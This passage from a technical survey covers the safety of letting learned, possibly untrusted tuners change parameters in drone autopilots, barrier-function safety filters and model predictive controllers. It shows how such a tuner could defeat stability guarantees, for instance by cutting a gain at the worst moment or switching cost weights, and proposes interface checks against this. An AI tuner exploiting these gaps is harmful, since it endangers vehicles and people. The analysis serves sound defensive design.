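A run failed if this gap exceeded a threshold calibrated on 31 missions, or if the controller's target stayed too far from the mission's target.

The search started from each parameter's default value and looked for the points above and below it where flight became unstable. It halved the remaining interval after every run, assuming that moving a parameter further in a harmful direction never makes flight stable again. In the first round, all other parameters stayed at their defaults. In the second, each of the others also took the lowest and highest values that had passed the first round. The remaining interval became the proposed range. Tests were also repeated in simulated wind.

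They found 89 faults, affecting 63 parameters:

| Fault | ArduPilot | PX4 |
|---|---|---|
| The autopilot accepts destabilising values outside the documented range | 36 | 27 |
| The documented range itself contains destabilising values | 6 | 20 |

Better enforcement of the documented ranges would fix the 63 faults in the first row but none of the 26 in the second. For three PX4 parameters, almost the entire documented range was unsafe even with every other parameter at its default. For ten of the 26 faulty ranges, the unsafe part grew when other parameters moved away from their defaults, as in the two-gain loop. In one case it rose from 1.7% of the range to 51.7%. One angle limit passed every test in still air, but 13% of its range failed in strong wind.

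Developers had already fixed two of the 89 faults. By publication they had confirmed eight of the other 87 and fixed seven, with the rest still under review. Kim and colleagues attribute the delay to having to check each fault across many vehicles and conditions. The low number of confirmations is therefore a poor indicator of how many of the faults are real.

### Searching for bad combinations

In *Control Parameters Considered Harmful*, Han, Ma and colleagues (2021) searched for harmful combinations of 20 ArduPilot 4.0.3 parameters that affect the drone's orientation and rotation. Flying every candidate would have taken too long, so they trained a neural network on logs of stable simulated flights to predict the drone's next state from its recent motion, sensor readings and parameter values. They then used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly mutates and recombines candidates and keeps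 the best, to look for values whose predicted motion differed most from the recorded flight.

This search flagged 2,319 settings. The researchers flew all of them in AirSim, a drone simulator, and counted a failure if the drone crashed, stayed almost still, persistently left its route or triggered the autopilot's warning of possible thrust loss. They confirmed failures for 2,036 settings. These included 968 thrust-loss warnings, which do not always end in a crash, 500 departures from the route and only two crashes. The researchers also tried 106 of the bad settings on real drones, and these also caused deviations or crashes. In one real flight, the pilot switched to landing mode by hand, but the drone could not stabilise and kept drifting away. A manual override may therefore fail if the bad gains remain in place.

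ArduPilot detected another 564 of the confirmed settings before flight and blocked take-off, but it accepted the same values once the drone was in the air, which is when a tuner operates.

The 2,036 failures come from a search designed to find failures, so they do not show what share of the settings within the documented ranges is unsafe. The paper reports no confirmation from ArduPilot's developers.

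To propose better ranges, Han and colleagues looked for boxes that contained as many of the tested settings as possible and as few unstable ones. These goals conflict, and the result was a list of 143 compromises. They describe three of them in detail:

| Proposed box | Tested settings inside | Unstable |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 28 | 1 |
| Medium | 91 | 29 |
| Wide | 236 | 133 |

Even the narrow box, which cuts some ranges by a third to a half, contained an unstable setting. For a smaller problem with six parameters, there was a box with no known failures, but it contained only seven tested settings.

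They also applied RVFuzzer's method to those six parameters, searched inside the ranges it produced, and confirmed 185 unstable settings. The method can miss such settings because it searches by halving intervals, which can skip a band of unstable values. For one sensor correction, the first midpoint passed, so the method never tested the unstable values between that midpoint and the default. It also tries the remaining parameters only at their defaults and extremes, so it can miss unstable values in between, such as the gain halfway between $K_1$ and $K_2$.

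### Later searches and the current ranges

Researchers have continued to find such faults in newer versions. *PGFuzz* (2021) varied commands and environmental conditions as well as parameters, and reports 156 new bugs in the ArduPilot, PX4 and Paparazzi autopilots. Developers confirmed 106 and had fixed nine by publication. *ConTest* uses Lyapunov functions of the control model to choose which settings to test and to detect failures. It found 253 faults in ArduPilot and PX4, of which 58 were new, and developers acknowledged 54.

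Wang and colleagues tested the documented ranges of the PID gains in ArduPilot 4.4.1 and a 1.15 version of PX4. In about 7,000 processor-hours of simulation, they found thousands of faulty settings in each of eight flight modes. With one of these settings, the drone circled its home position and never landed, although all three gains were within their documented ranges. ArduPilot's developers acknowledged that bug.

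The researchers then tried to map the stable region instead of setting another range for each parameter. They started from the three-gain inequality and corrected the boundary with simulated flights. The true boundary was jagged and differed between flight modes. On average, 92% of the settings they rejected using the map were faulty, but they failed to reject 15% of the faulty ones. The map would help a person avoid mistakes, but an untrusted tuner could still choose one of the faulty settings it leaves in.

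### What the ranges promise

The studies show that an interface cannot rely on the documented ranges as safety limits. They do not refute any formal proof of stability, because these autopilots have none. Experienced users do not treat the ranges as safety limits. In the forum thread *How to handle suggest parameters outside of range?*, one user calls them suggestions, useful mainly for catching typing errors, and mentions owning three quadcopters that need a hover-throttle value below the documented minimum. The ranges therefore exclude some settings that work, in addition to including some that are unstable.

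An operator can add a stricter check, because ArduPilot lets a script on the drone handle incoming parameter changes. The script could test a condition on several gains together, or accept only complete settings from a tested list, like the quadrotor's table of 14 gains. It would have to apply each new setting as a whole, because a mixture of old and new gains could be unstable. Like projection in adaptive control, the check protects the loop only if the set it enforces is safe.

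The searches also looked only for bad individual settings and did not look for harmful sequences of changes between good ones. Removing every unstable setting from the permitted set would therefore give, at most, a guarantee that holds while the settings stay fixed.

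## Safety filters whose caution is learned

An operator who doesn't trust a controller can leave its settings alone and put a safety filter between the controller and the motors. The filter passes safe commands through and corrects the others. Its most important setting determines how early it intervenes. A fixed value often makes the filter intervene too early in one situation and too late in another, so researchers now let learned models choose the value during operation. The filter's guarantee holds for almost anything the model does if the robot can stop instantly. If the robot needs distance to brake, the model can void the guarantee by making the filter intervene too late, or by suddenly making it more cautious.

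### The barrier condition

Most of these filters use a control barrier function, a function $h$ of the state that is zero or positive at safe states and negative at unsafe ones. For a robot near a wall, $h$ can simply be the distance to the wall. Garg, Usevitch and colleagues (2023), in *Advances in the Theory of Control Barrier Functions*, give the standard condition on how fast $h$ may fall:

$$\dot h \ge -\alpha(h),$$

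where $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0) = 0$. Far from the boundary, $h$ may fall quickly. The permitted rate shrinks as $h$ approaches zero, and at $h = 0$ it may not fall at all. The states with $h \ge 0$ therefore form an invariant set. A common choice is $\alpha(h) = ph$, where the gain $p$ is the setting. A large $p$ lets the robot approach fast and slow down late, and a small $p$ makes it slow down early.

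At every moment, the filter looks for the command closest to the proposed one that satisfies this condition. If the rate of $h$ depends linearly on the command, so that $\dot h = a + b\cdot u$, the search is a quadratic program, as Schoellig and colleagues note. With one condition and no limits on the command, the answer is a formula. The filter keeps the proposed command $u_0$ if $a + b\cdot u_0 + ph \ge 0$, and otherwise applies

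$$u = u_0 - \frac{a + b\cdot u_0 + ph}{|b|^2}\,b.$$

The correction acts only along $b$, the direction in which the command raises $h$ fastest, and it is just large enough to meet the condition.

Suppose a robot is 2 metres from a wall and its controller requests 1.5 metres per second towards it. With $p = 0.5$, the filter lowers the command to its limit of 1 metre per second. With $p = 1$, the limit is 2 metres per second and the command passes unchanged.

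### Robots that can stop instantly

In that example the command sets the robot's speed, so it acts directly on the rate of $h$. The tuner may then change $p$ at any time and in any direction. As long as $p$ stays between 0 and some maximum $P$, the condition gives $\dot h \ge -Ph$ whatever the tuner does, and therefore

$$h(t) \ge h(0)\,e^{-Pt}.$$

The robot may come very close to the wall but never reaches it. The set $h \ge 0$ doesn't depend on $p$, so changing $p$ cannot put the robot outside it. The function $h$ has the same role here as a shared Lyapunov function has for stability.

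$p$ needs a maximum. Without one, $p$ could grow in proportion to 1 divided by the robot's distance from the wall, and a robot driving at the wall at constant speed would satisfy the condition all the way. Computers also update commands at intervals, which limits $p$ in practice. A robot that holds its speed for $\Delta t$ seconds covers up to $p\,\Delta t$ times its distance from the wall, so $p$ must stay below $1/\Delta t$. At 20 updates per second, $p$ must stay below 20.

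Zhao, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-by-Design Neural Network Controllers*, trained a controller and its gain together, and built the correction into the controller's last layer instead of running a separate optimisation. Their theorem allows $\alpha$ to be a neural network that depends on the whole state, under three conditions: it must be zero when $h = 0$, it must not change abruptly with $h$, and some permitted command must always satisfy the constraint. They tested the design on a simulated point robot that had to pass three obstacles, and measured cost by how far the commands departed from an unsafe reference controller:

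| Controller | Cost | Share of constraints violated |
|---|---|---|
| Filter with a fixed gain of 0.1 | 1,095 | 0% |
| Filter with a fixed gain of 10 | 379 | 0% |
| Learned gain, built-in correction | 226 | 0% |
| Learned gain, ordinary network with a penalty | 19 million | 2.67% |

With the fixed gain of 0.1, the robot was safe but never reached its goal. The learned gain removed this excess caution without breaking a constraint. However, nothing keeps the network's multiplier on $h$ positive, so an untrusted tuner could make it negative. The robot would then have to move away from the obstacle, perhaps faster than it can. Clipping the multiplier at zero removes this problem for fixed obstacles, because standing still then always satisfies the condition.

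The guarantee covers safety but not progress. If the tuner holds $p$ at zero, the filter blocks every movement towards the wall, including useful ones. Even with a sensible gain, a filter can stop a robot in front of an obstacle when the original controller would have reached the target. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (Chen, Mestres and colleagues, 2026) reduces this effect by training the gain, the controller and the filter's weighting of corrections together. It places no limit on the commands and uses a single positive number as the gain, so the filter remains safe throughout training.

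Success on robots whose speed is commanded directly is weak evidence that a safety filter will work on other robots. In *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?*, Kim (2026) simulated one such robot among ten fixed obstacles, running 100 trials at each of five gains from 1 to 5. It never collided, and neither did a robot arm with directly commanded joint speeds. But a crude rule that only required the next position to be free of obstacles did equally well. These robots stay where they are when the command is zero, so almost any check keeps them safe.

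Even in this case, the guarantee fails when obstacles move, because standing still no longer preserves the distance. In Kim's simulated crowd of 20 moving obstacles, a learned policy that directly commanded speed collided in 19.4% of runs without a filter and in 10.8% with one. Kim attributes the remaining collisions to constraints that can conflict when the robot's speed is limited, and to errors from updating at intervals.

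### When the brakes are too weak

A car cannot change its speed instantly. Suppose a car is at distance $d$ from a wall, drives towards it at speed $v$, and can brake at no more than 5 m/s². The barrier function is again $h = d$, and the condition requires

$$v \le pd.$$

The brakes don't appear in this condition, because braking changes the speed and only later the distance. The filter therefore treats the margin $s = pd - v$ as a second barrier function and requires $\dot s \ge -qs$, where $q$ is a second gain. This construction is called a higher-order control barrier function. If $p$ is constant, it requires the car to brake at a rate of at least

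$$pv - qs.$$

When the car drives at the limit, $s$ is zero and the required braking is $pv$. At 50 metres from the wall, the gains compare as follows:

| Gain $p$ | Permitted speed | Braking the filter requires | Distance needed to stop at 5 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10 m/s | 2 m/s² | 10 m |
| 0.3 | 15 m/s | 4.5 m/s² | 22.5 m |
| 0.4 | 20 m/s | 8 m/s² | 40 m |
| 0.5 | 25 m/s | 12.5 m/s² | 62.5 m |

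At $p = 0.3$ the brakes are strong enough. At $p = 0.5$ the filter has no solution, and the car hits the wall at about 11 m/s even with the brakes fully on. At $p = 0.4$ the filter also has no solution, although the car could still stop before the wall. The rule $v \le pd$ requires the hardest braking at the start, when the car is fastest, and the brakes can't deliver the required 8 m/s².

The theorem about control barrier functions requires that, at each state in the certified set, at least one permitted command satisfies the inequality. For the car, this means $p^2d \le 5$ at the largest distance where the filter has to work. If that distance is 50 metres, the largest constant gain $p$ is about 0.316. If the car never exceeds 15 m/s, any constant $p$ up to one third works at every distance.

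Kim calls $h$ a candidate until someone has checked this condition under the real limits, and argues that many published safety claims skip the check. In his simulations of a robot with momentum and a maximum acceleration of 5 m/s², both gains had the same value, and he tested five speed limits from 1 to 5 m/s:

| Value of both gains | Collisions, over the five speed limits |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0% |
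| 2 | 0% |
| 3 | 0–33% |
| 4 | 17–68% |
| 5 | 50–82% |

The solver returned no solution in at most 8% of trials, far fewer than ended in a collision. An interface that monitored only for solver failures would therefore have missed most of the collisions. Kim also warns that the zeros in the first two rows do not prove those gains valid. The crude rule that had worked for robots without momentum led to collisions in 87–93% of trials when adapted to look two steps ahead.

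### When more caution causes a crash

Even if $p$ is limited to values that work when held constant, the guarantee holds only while $p$ stays fixed. The certified set, $v \le pd$, depends on $p$, so changing $p$ moves its boundary.

Suppose the car is at 50 metres and driving at 15 m/s, the limit for $p = 0.3$ at that distance, when the tuner cuts $p$ to 0.2. The limit drops to 10 m/s, so the car is now outside the certified set, although it could stop in 22.5 metres. A tuner that follows spoken instructions might make this cut when a passenger asks the car to drive more carefully.

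What happens next depends on the second gain. Take $q = 0.2$ and a driver who always goes as fast as the filter allows. The margin $s$ starts at −5 m/s and shrinks towards zero as $-5e^{-0.2t}$. The distance to the wall is then

$$d(t) = (50 - 5t)\,e^{-0.2t},$$

which reaches zero after 10 seconds. The car hits the wall at about 0.7 m/s. The filter had a solution at every moment and never needed to brake harder than 4 m/s². If the tuner had left $p$ at 0.3, the distance would have followed $50e^{-0.3t}$ and the car would never have reached the wall.

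The car crashes because the second condition keeps the margin from becoming negative only inside the certified set. Outside the set, the condition makes the margin return towards zero, but the car can reach the wall first. With $q$ between 0.3 and 0.4, the car would have recovered in time. A larger $q$ would at first have required braking harder than 5 m/s².

### The missing derivative

A gradual cut causes the same trouble unless the filter accounts for it. If $p$ changes with time, the rate of change of the margin $s = \dot h + ph$ contains an extra term, and the full condition is

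$$\ddot h + p\dot h + \dot p\,h + q(\dot h + ph) \ge 0.$$

Analysis at constant $p$ cannot reveal the term $\dot p\,h$, just as it could not reveal the term $\dot K z$ in the scheduled controllers. For the car, the required braking becomes

$$pv - \dot p\,d - qs.$$

A filter that omits the term brakes more than necessary when $p$ rises, because the braking needed falls, and too little when $p$ falls, because the braking needed rises. At 50 metres and 15 m/s, the car already needs 4.5 of its 5 m/s². The remaining 0.5 m/s² lets $p$ fall by only 0.01 per second at first, though this limit grows as the car slows. With the brakes fully on, $p$ can fall to 0.2 after about 1.7 seconds without the car leaving the certified set.

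These numbers give a rule that an interface can enforce on any tuner. Let $P$ be the largest permitted gain and $r$ the fastest rate at which the gain may fall. Within 50 metres of the wall, the brakes are always strong enough if

$$P^2 + r \le 0.1.$$

The gain may rise at any speed, even in jumps, because a higher $p$ only enlarges the certified set. With a ceiling of 0.3, the gain may fall by up to 0.01 per second, and with a ceiling of 0.2, by up to 0.06 per second. The filter must also include the derivative term. The car then stays safe for every sequence of gains the interface lets through.

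For plants with slower responses, the constraint contains more derivatives of the gains. *Rate-Tunable Control Barrier Functions* (Parwana and Panagou, 2023) shows that a third-order constraint contains the second derivative of the first gain. For a drone whose motor commands affect its position only through the fourth derivative, the constraint contains the gain's third derivative. The interface then has to smooth the gain as well as limit its rate of change.

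### BarrierNet

*BarrierNet* (Xiao, Hasani and colleagues, 2021) is an early example of building such a filter into a neural network. The first layers produce a proposed command and the positive gains of the barrier conditions, and the last layer solves the quadratic program. Because the solution is differentiable, ordinary gradient training can adjust the gains along with the rest of the network.

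Their theorem states that the system is safe if each gain is a Lipschitz function of the network's input. The proof starts with the last inequality, which the filter enforces, and works back one derivative at a time to $h \ge 0$. Each step is valid only if the inequality contains the full rate of change, including the part due to the changing gain. The system must also start inside all the certified sets, and at every moment some permitted command must satisfy the constraints. The theorem does not list this last condition, even though the optimisation includes limits on the commands.

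Xiao and colleagues include $\dot p$ in the constraint for their wheeled robot, but say it can be set to zero because the filter solves its optimisation at discrete times. They do the same for a robot moving in three dimensions. The derivative is zero within each time step if $p$ is held constant there, but $p$ then changes between steps, where no constraint accounts for the change. At a given distance, lowering $p$ by 0.001 a hundred times reduces the car's margin as much as lowering it by 0.1 once. The theorem covers the constraint with the derivative, so it does not cover the one used in the experiments with these two robots.

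Xiao and colleagues trained the wheeled robot on 100 trajectories around an obstacle with a radius of 6 metres and then tested it with larger obstacles. BarrierNet avoided all of them and stayed closer to the ideal path than a filter with fixed gains, while an ordinary network collided. BarrierNet's gains varied along the way, but they came from a network trained on safe driving. The experiments did not test an untrusted tuner, which could cut the gains at the worst moment.

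Their other test, in which cars merge from two roads, does not involve that derivative. Each car must stay at least 1.8 seconds behind the car ahead, and because this constraint includes speed, acceleration already appears in its first derivative. All ten trained versions were safe when the cars in the training examples kept well inside the limit. When the cars in the examples drove exactly at the limit, the gap sometimes fell slightly below 1.8 seconds between updates, which Xiao and colleagues list as a limitation.

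### Correcting the tuner's updates

Parwana and Panagou treat the gains as part of the system's state, with their own equations of motion. The software that changes a gain can then include the gain's derivative in the constraint. Users may supply any update rule, even a rough heuristic, and the method replaces each requested gain with the nearest one that passes two tests.

For the car, the first test keeps the current state inside the certified set, which requires $p \ge v/d$. When the car is at the limit for $p = 0.3$, the method rejects a request for 0.2 and keeps 0.3, or slightly more if the designer adds a margin. This prevents the slow crash described above, but a driver who stays at the limit can keep $p$ from being lowered indefinitely. The second test raises $q$ until the strongest available braking satisfies the constraint. With several constraints, a small optimisation searches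 for gains that let one command satisfy all of them.

In one simulation, a 1,650 kg car approached a slower one from 100 metres behind. It could brake at no more than 0.4 times the acceleration of gravity and had to stay at least 10 metres back. With constant gains, the filter reached a point before the end of the 50-second run where it no longer had a solution. With adjustable gains, $q$ rose from 0.7 as the car neared its braking limit and later returned to 0.7. The filter had a solution throughout, and the car kept the required distance.

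The two tests cover only the present moment or one time step ahead, which is not enough when the tuner is untrusted. Suppose the tuner has raised $p$ to 0.5, and the car is 50 metres from the wall at 24 m/s. Its speed is below the limit of 25 m/s, so it is inside the certified set, and with $q = 7$ full braking satisfies the constraint. But the car needs 57.6 metres to stop. As it approaches the wall, $v/d$ grows, and the method can keep raising $p$ to match, finding a formally acceptable gain at every moment until the car hits the wall at almost 9 m/s.

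Parwana and Panagou's main theorem excludes this case, because it assumes that the gains stay within a bounded set and that a suitable command exists at all future times. Under those assumptions, they prove that such gains exist exactly when the system can be kept safe, but the theorem doesn't show how to find them. In tests with a vehicle caught between two moving ones, adjusting the gains always delayed failure, but the vehicle still failed from some starting positions. With an untrusted tuner, the method needs an upper limit on the gains, derived from the brakes, such as 0.316 for the car.

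### Testing gains by prediction

Looking further ahead catches more bad gains. Kim, Kee and Panagou (2025), in *Learning to Adapt Control Barrier Functions Under Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty*, present a method called OA-CBF (online adaptive control barrier function), in which a learned model judges gains instead of producing them. At each update the method samples candidate gains near the current ones and puts them through a series of checks:

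1. It discards any candidate whose certified set does not contain the current state. For the car at its limit, this rules out the cut from 0.3 to 0.2.
2. Four neural networks predict how close the system would come to violating its constraints over a period ahead if the candidate stayed in force. If the four disagree too much, the method discards the candidate as unfamiliar.
3. For each network, the average of the worst 1% of predicted outcomes must still be acceptable.
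4. Among the remaining candidates, the method picks the one with the fastest predicted progress.

Omitting the derivative is correct because the gains stay constant between updates and the first check handles the jump at each update. One theorem states that the system remains safe if every chosen gain is actually valid over the predicted period and the next update comes before that period ends. It would apply to candidates from any source, including an untrusted tuner, if trusted software carried out the check exactly.

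The networks only estimate the answer, however. The designers used 200,000 simulated trajectories to set the disagreement threshold so that at least 95% of familiar situations pass. This limits how often the method rejects a familiar situation, but not how often it accepts an unfamiliar one. The 1% criterion is applied to the networks' own predicted distributions, which may be wrong. An acceptable candidate is also not guaranteed to exist at the next update. If none does, the suggested fallback is to reduce the gains gradually, which Kim, Kee and Panagou say carries no safety guarantee. In the braking example, such a reduction puts the car outside its certified set.

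They compared the method with others on four simulated vehicles among 24 to 60 obstacles, with 1,000 runs per method and vehicle. The table gives the percentage of runs that reached the goal, followed by the percentage that ended in a collision or left the permitted area:

| Gains | Wheeled robot | Drone in a plane | Drone in 3D | Car-like vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, low | 22.7 / 42.9 | 0 / 2.6 | 14.7 / 0 | 3.6 / 93.0 |
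| Fixed, high | 16.7 / 0.3 | 1.6 / 1.3 | 46.4 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| BarrierNet | 15.1 / 65.9 | 0 / 4.4 | 0 / 100 | 1.0 / 98.5 |
| OA-CBF | 93.6 / 0 | 96.7 / 0 | 99.7 / 0 | 93.4 / 0 |

Most of the remaining runs ended because the filter had no solution or the time ran out. With the high fixed gains, for example, the filter for the car-like vehicle failed to find a solution at some point in every run. Low gains were not reliable either. One possible reason is that a low gain can require a robot to retreat from an approaching obstacle faster than it can move.

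The results for OA-CBF are strong, but 1,000 runs without a collision are compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 0.3%. BarrierNet's failures are weak evidence about the effect of the missing derivative, because the benchmark also has tight limits on the commands. The wheeled robot could change its speed by only 0.5 m/s², and on the planar drone, BarrierNet's filter reached a point where it had no solution in 95.6% of runs. The underlying filters also differed between methods, since the fixed-gain methods used a version that plans several steps ahead.

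### Building the brakes into the barrier

The car's difficulties come from the choice of $h$. Distance alone ignores the brakes, and the rule $v \le pd$ brings them in through a setting that the tuner controls. Kim gives the exact condition under which a vehicle with limited brakes can still stop. For the car, the distance must be at least $v^2/10$. The distance left over after an emergency stop can itself serve as the barrier function:

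$$h = d - \frac{v^2}{10}.$$

If the car brakes at rate $u$, then

$$\dot h = v\left(\frac{u}{5} - 1\right).$$

The brakes now appear in the first derivative, so the condition $\dot h \ge -ph$ needs no second gain and no derivative of $p$. Full braking makes $\dot h$ zero, which satisfies the condition for every $p \ge 0$, so the filter always has a solution. The certified set no longer depends on $p$, so changing $p$ cannot move its boundary. The car therefore stays safe for every sequence of gains between zero and any fixed maximum, apart from small errors due to updating at intervals.

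At 50 metres and 15 m/s, this filter requires braking of at least 2.25 m/s² with a gain of $p = 0.3$ and about 3.2 m/s² with $p = 0.2$. The cut in $p$ that caused a crash before now only makes the car brake harder. With $p = 0$ the car has to brake fully, and with $p$ above about 0.55 it need not brake yet. A poor tuner can still make the ride jerky or stop the car far from the wall.

The guarantee depends on the assumption that the car can brake at 5 m/s². If a wet road reduces the braking to 4 m/s², a car driving at the filter's limit of 22.4 m/s at 50 metres needs 62.5 metres to stop. The designer should therefore calculate $h$ with the weakest braking the car might have, although this lowers the speeds the filter allows on a dry road.

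The stopping distance for a car approaching a wall is a one-line formula. The corresponding function for a robot with many joints or a drone among obstacles is much harder to find. Kim, Kee and Panagou note that direct numerical calculation on a full grid is generally practical only up to five state variables. Schoellig and colleagues describe a method called model predictive shielding, which avoids computing the function. Before applying a command, the method simulates a fixed backup manoeuvre, such as an emergency stop, from the state the command would lead to. If the backup would fail from there, the method starts the backup immediately instead of applying the command.

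## Predictive controllers tuned by reinforcement learning and language models

Model predictive shielding simulates a backup manoeuvre before it lets a command through. Model predictive control (MPC) builds the whole controller on such predictions. At every step it plans a sequence of commands that keeps the system within its limits, applies the first command, and plans again from the new state. One part of the proof that this works shows that the system stays within its limits, and the other shows that it settles at its target. The setting a tuner changes determines which part it can break.

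### Planning over a horizon

Bøhn, Gros and colleagues (2021) explain in *Reinforcement Learning of the Prediction Horizon in Model Predictive Control* that MPC is common in the process industries because it handles complex systems while respecting their limits. It also needs an accurate model, a lot of computation and careful tuning, so it is an obvious candidate for a learned tuner.

From the current state $x_0$, the controller looks for the commands that minimise

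$$\sum_{i=0}^{N-1} \ell(x_i,u_i) + F(x_N), \qquad x_{i+1} = f(x_i,u_i),$$

while every state and command stays within its limits. The function $f$ is the model, and the number of steps $N$ is the horizon. The stage cost $\ell$ penalises distance from the target and large commands, each with its own weight. The terminal cost $F$ stands for everything after the horizon. The plan must also end in a terminal set, a region around the target where a simple backup controller is known to work.

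A cart on a frictionless track will serve as the example. Its position $p$ and velocity $v$ follow

$$p(k+1) = p(k) + v(k), \qquad v(k+1) = v(k) + u(k),$$

and it should come to rest at $p = 0$.

### The proof in two parts

The standard proof assumes the model is exact. It also assumes that, inside the terminal set, the backup controller respects the limits, keeps the state in the set, and lowers $F$ by at least the stage cost at every step.

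Suppose the controller has a valid plan and applies its first command. The state moves to where the plan predicted, so the remaining $N-1$ commands still lead into the terminal set. Adding one command from the backup controller gives a full plan of $N$ steps. A valid plan therefore exists at the next step and, by the same argument, at every later step. This property, called recursive feasibility, keeps the system within its limits indefinitely.

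The second part compares costs. Let $V(x)$ be the cost of the best plan from state $x$. The extended plan no longer includes the first stage cost, and the extra command at the end adds nothing overall, because $F$ falls by at least as much as that command costs. The best new plan is at least as cheap, so

$$V(x_1) \le V(x_0) - \ell(x_0,u_0).$$

The optimal cost falls at every step and is therefore a Lyapunov function.

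### Changing the cost weights

The first part of the proof doesn't involve the cost, so if the limits, the model and the terminal set are the same for all weights, a valid plan stays valid whatever weights the tuner picks. *Learning for MPC with Stability & Safety Guarantees* (Gros and Zanon, 2020) makes the same point about learning that doesn't change the model or the constraints, and adds that adjusting the cost is in principle enough to reach optimal performance. But designers often compute the terminal set from the weights, so an interface that relies on this argument has to fix one terminal set in advance.

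The second part fails because a change of weights replaces $V$ with a different function. Let the cart's stage cost be $p^2 + ru^2$, where the weight $r$ is the setting, and let the horizon be so long that its end hardly matters. With $r = 0$ only position counts, and the controller stops the cart at the target in two steps. With $r = 150$ it moves gently. Away from the limits, the commands and optimal costs are

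$$r = 0: \quad u = -p - 2v, \qquad V_0 = p^2 + (p+v)^2,$$

$$r = 150: \quad u = -\tfrac{1}{15}p - 0.4v, \qquad V_{150} = 6p^2 + 30pv + 75v^2.$$

Either weight, held constant, brings the cart to rest. Now let the tuner choose $r = 0$ for one step, $r = 150$ for three, and repeat:

| Step | $r$ for the next command | $(p, v)$ | $V_0$ | $V_{150}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | (10, 0) | 200 | 600 |
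| 1 | 150 | (10, −10) | 100 | 5,100 |
| 2 | 150 | (0, −6.67) | 44 | 3,333 |
| 3 | 150 | (−6.67, −4) | 158 | 2,267 |
| 4 | 0 | (−10.67, −1.96) | 273 | 1,595 |
| 5 | 150 | (−12.62, 12.62) | 159 | 8,125 |

Each cost falls whenever its own weight is in force, as the proof requires. But the first command launches the cart at high speed, and the plan relies on an equally hard command to stop it one step later. Under the new weight, braking that hard would add too much to the cost, so the cart coasts past the target. The swings grow by 26% every four steps.

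If the track and the motor have limits, the first part of the proof still holds, and the cart stays within those limits. Near the target, however, the limits don't affect the plan, and the alternation keeps driving the cart away, so it never settles.

An interface can repair the second part by comparing all plans under one fixed reference cost. It stores the current plan and accepts a new one only if the new plan's reference cost is no higher than that of the stored plan's remaining steps, extended by the backup controller. Those steps are always available, so the controller never runs out of plans. The stored plan's reference cost falls at every step, whatever weights the tuner picks. With $r = 150$ as the reference, the remaining plan at step 4 costs 1,595 and the tuner's two-step stop costs about 56,000, so the interface rejects the stop and the cart continues gently towards its target.

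### A catalogue of weights for a self-driving van

Zarrouki, Spanakakis and Betz (2024), in *A Safe Reinforcement Learning driven Weights-varying Model Predictive Control*, restrict the tuner to a catalogue of weight sets. Their predictive controller steers a simulated Volkswagen T7 along a racing line. An automated search tried 450 sets and kept those with the best trade-offs between following the line and holding the target speed. Each set kept also had to hold the vehicle within its acceleration limits and a maximum deviation from the line. A neural network then chose one of 26 sets every 1.6 seconds, based on the vehicle's state and the road ahead.

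The trained network achieved a better trade-off than any single set, including on a track not used in the search or the training. An untrained network drove about as well as a controller tuned by a human expert, and Zarrouki and colleagues conclude that the method is safe even before training.

That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. The search tested each set on its own, and both weights in the cart example would pass such a test. The untrained network used only part of the catalogue, and an arbitrary network is unlikely to produce the worst sequence. The 1.6-second hold acts as a dwell time, but nobody derived it from the growth that changing weights can cause. No proof covers switching, and the design has no way to block a catalogue entry at a bad moment.

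The catalogue also includes the penalties for violating constraints. Like many practical controllers, this one has soft constraints, which let the solver exceed a limit and incur a penalty so that it always finds some plan. When a tuner sets the penalties, it partly decides how strictly the limits hold, and the first part of the proof no longer guarantees that the vehicle respects them.

*Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via MPC Solver-Gradient Guidance for Weights-varying MPC* (2026) aims to speed up the training of the reinforcement learning tuner with gradients from the predictive controller's solver.

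### Changing the horizon

A shorter horizon reduces computation but gives the plan fewer steps to reach the terminal set. Suppose the cart's command cannot exceed 1 in size, and every plan must end with the cart at rest at the target. From rest at a distance of 9, the quickest plan takes six steps, three to accelerate and three to brake. After the first command, five steps remain, so a horizon of five has a solution but a horizon of four does not. Any horizon longer than five also has a solution, because the cart can wait at the target.

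The old plan thus still works if the horizon grows by any amount or shrinks by one step per cycle. The cost argument also holds, because the remaining steps cost less than the whole plan did and a longer horizon never raises the cost of the best plan. A larger cut can leave the controller without a plan, or with one that costs more than the old plan because the cart has to arrive sooner. If the tuner sets only the horizon and the model is exact, an interface that limits cuts to one step per cycle therefore gives an any-sequence guarantee.

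In the horizon study by Bøhn and colleagues, a network picks a horizon from 1 to 50 at every time step. It was trained on 10 minutes of simulated operation for a pendulum balanced on a cart and 25 minutes for a vehicle that follows a path among obstacles. On ten fixed test runs per task, the learned horizon lowered the total cost, which includes computation, by about 4% for the pendulum and 8% for the vehicle compared with the best constant horizon. The gain was larger for the vehicle because no single horizon suited every situation. The vehicle tended to stand still in front of large obstacles with a horizon of 5, while with long horizons the controller relied on uncertain positions of distant obstacles.

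The controller of Bøhn and colleagues has no terminal set, so the two-part proof doesn't apply even at a constant horizon. A learned estimate of future costs replaces $F$. A penalty discourages the network from breaking constraints, but no check can reject its choice, and they leave stability guarantees to future work. They also describe older methods that include a check. In one, by Krener, the controller tries successively longer horizons until its stability criteria hold. This search could start from the horizon that an untrusted tuner requests.

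The same group then used a network to set when the controller plans. In *Optimization of the Model Predictive Control Meta-Parameters Through Reinforcement Learning* (Bøhn, Gros and colleagues, 2021), the controller follows its old plan, with small linear corrections, until the network triggers a new one. On the simulated pendulum, this cut computation by 36% and improved control by 18.4% over the best ordinary predictive controller. Following the old plan is safe with an exact model and a terminal set, because the first part of the proof relies on those same steps. On a real plant, however, prediction errors accumulate until the next plan. The paper states that the method does not ensure recursive feasibility, stability or compliance with limits on the state.

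### Changing the model or the safety margins

Changing the model can break both parts of the proof. Suppose the cart approaches a wall at speed 4 and can brake by 1 per step. It needs a distance of 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 10 to stop. If the brakes in the tuner's model are twice as strong, the controller predicts a stopping distance of 4 + 2 = 6. At a distance of 8, the controller still finds a valid plan, although the cart can no longer avoid the wall. The cost calculated with the wrong model is also not guaranteed to fall.

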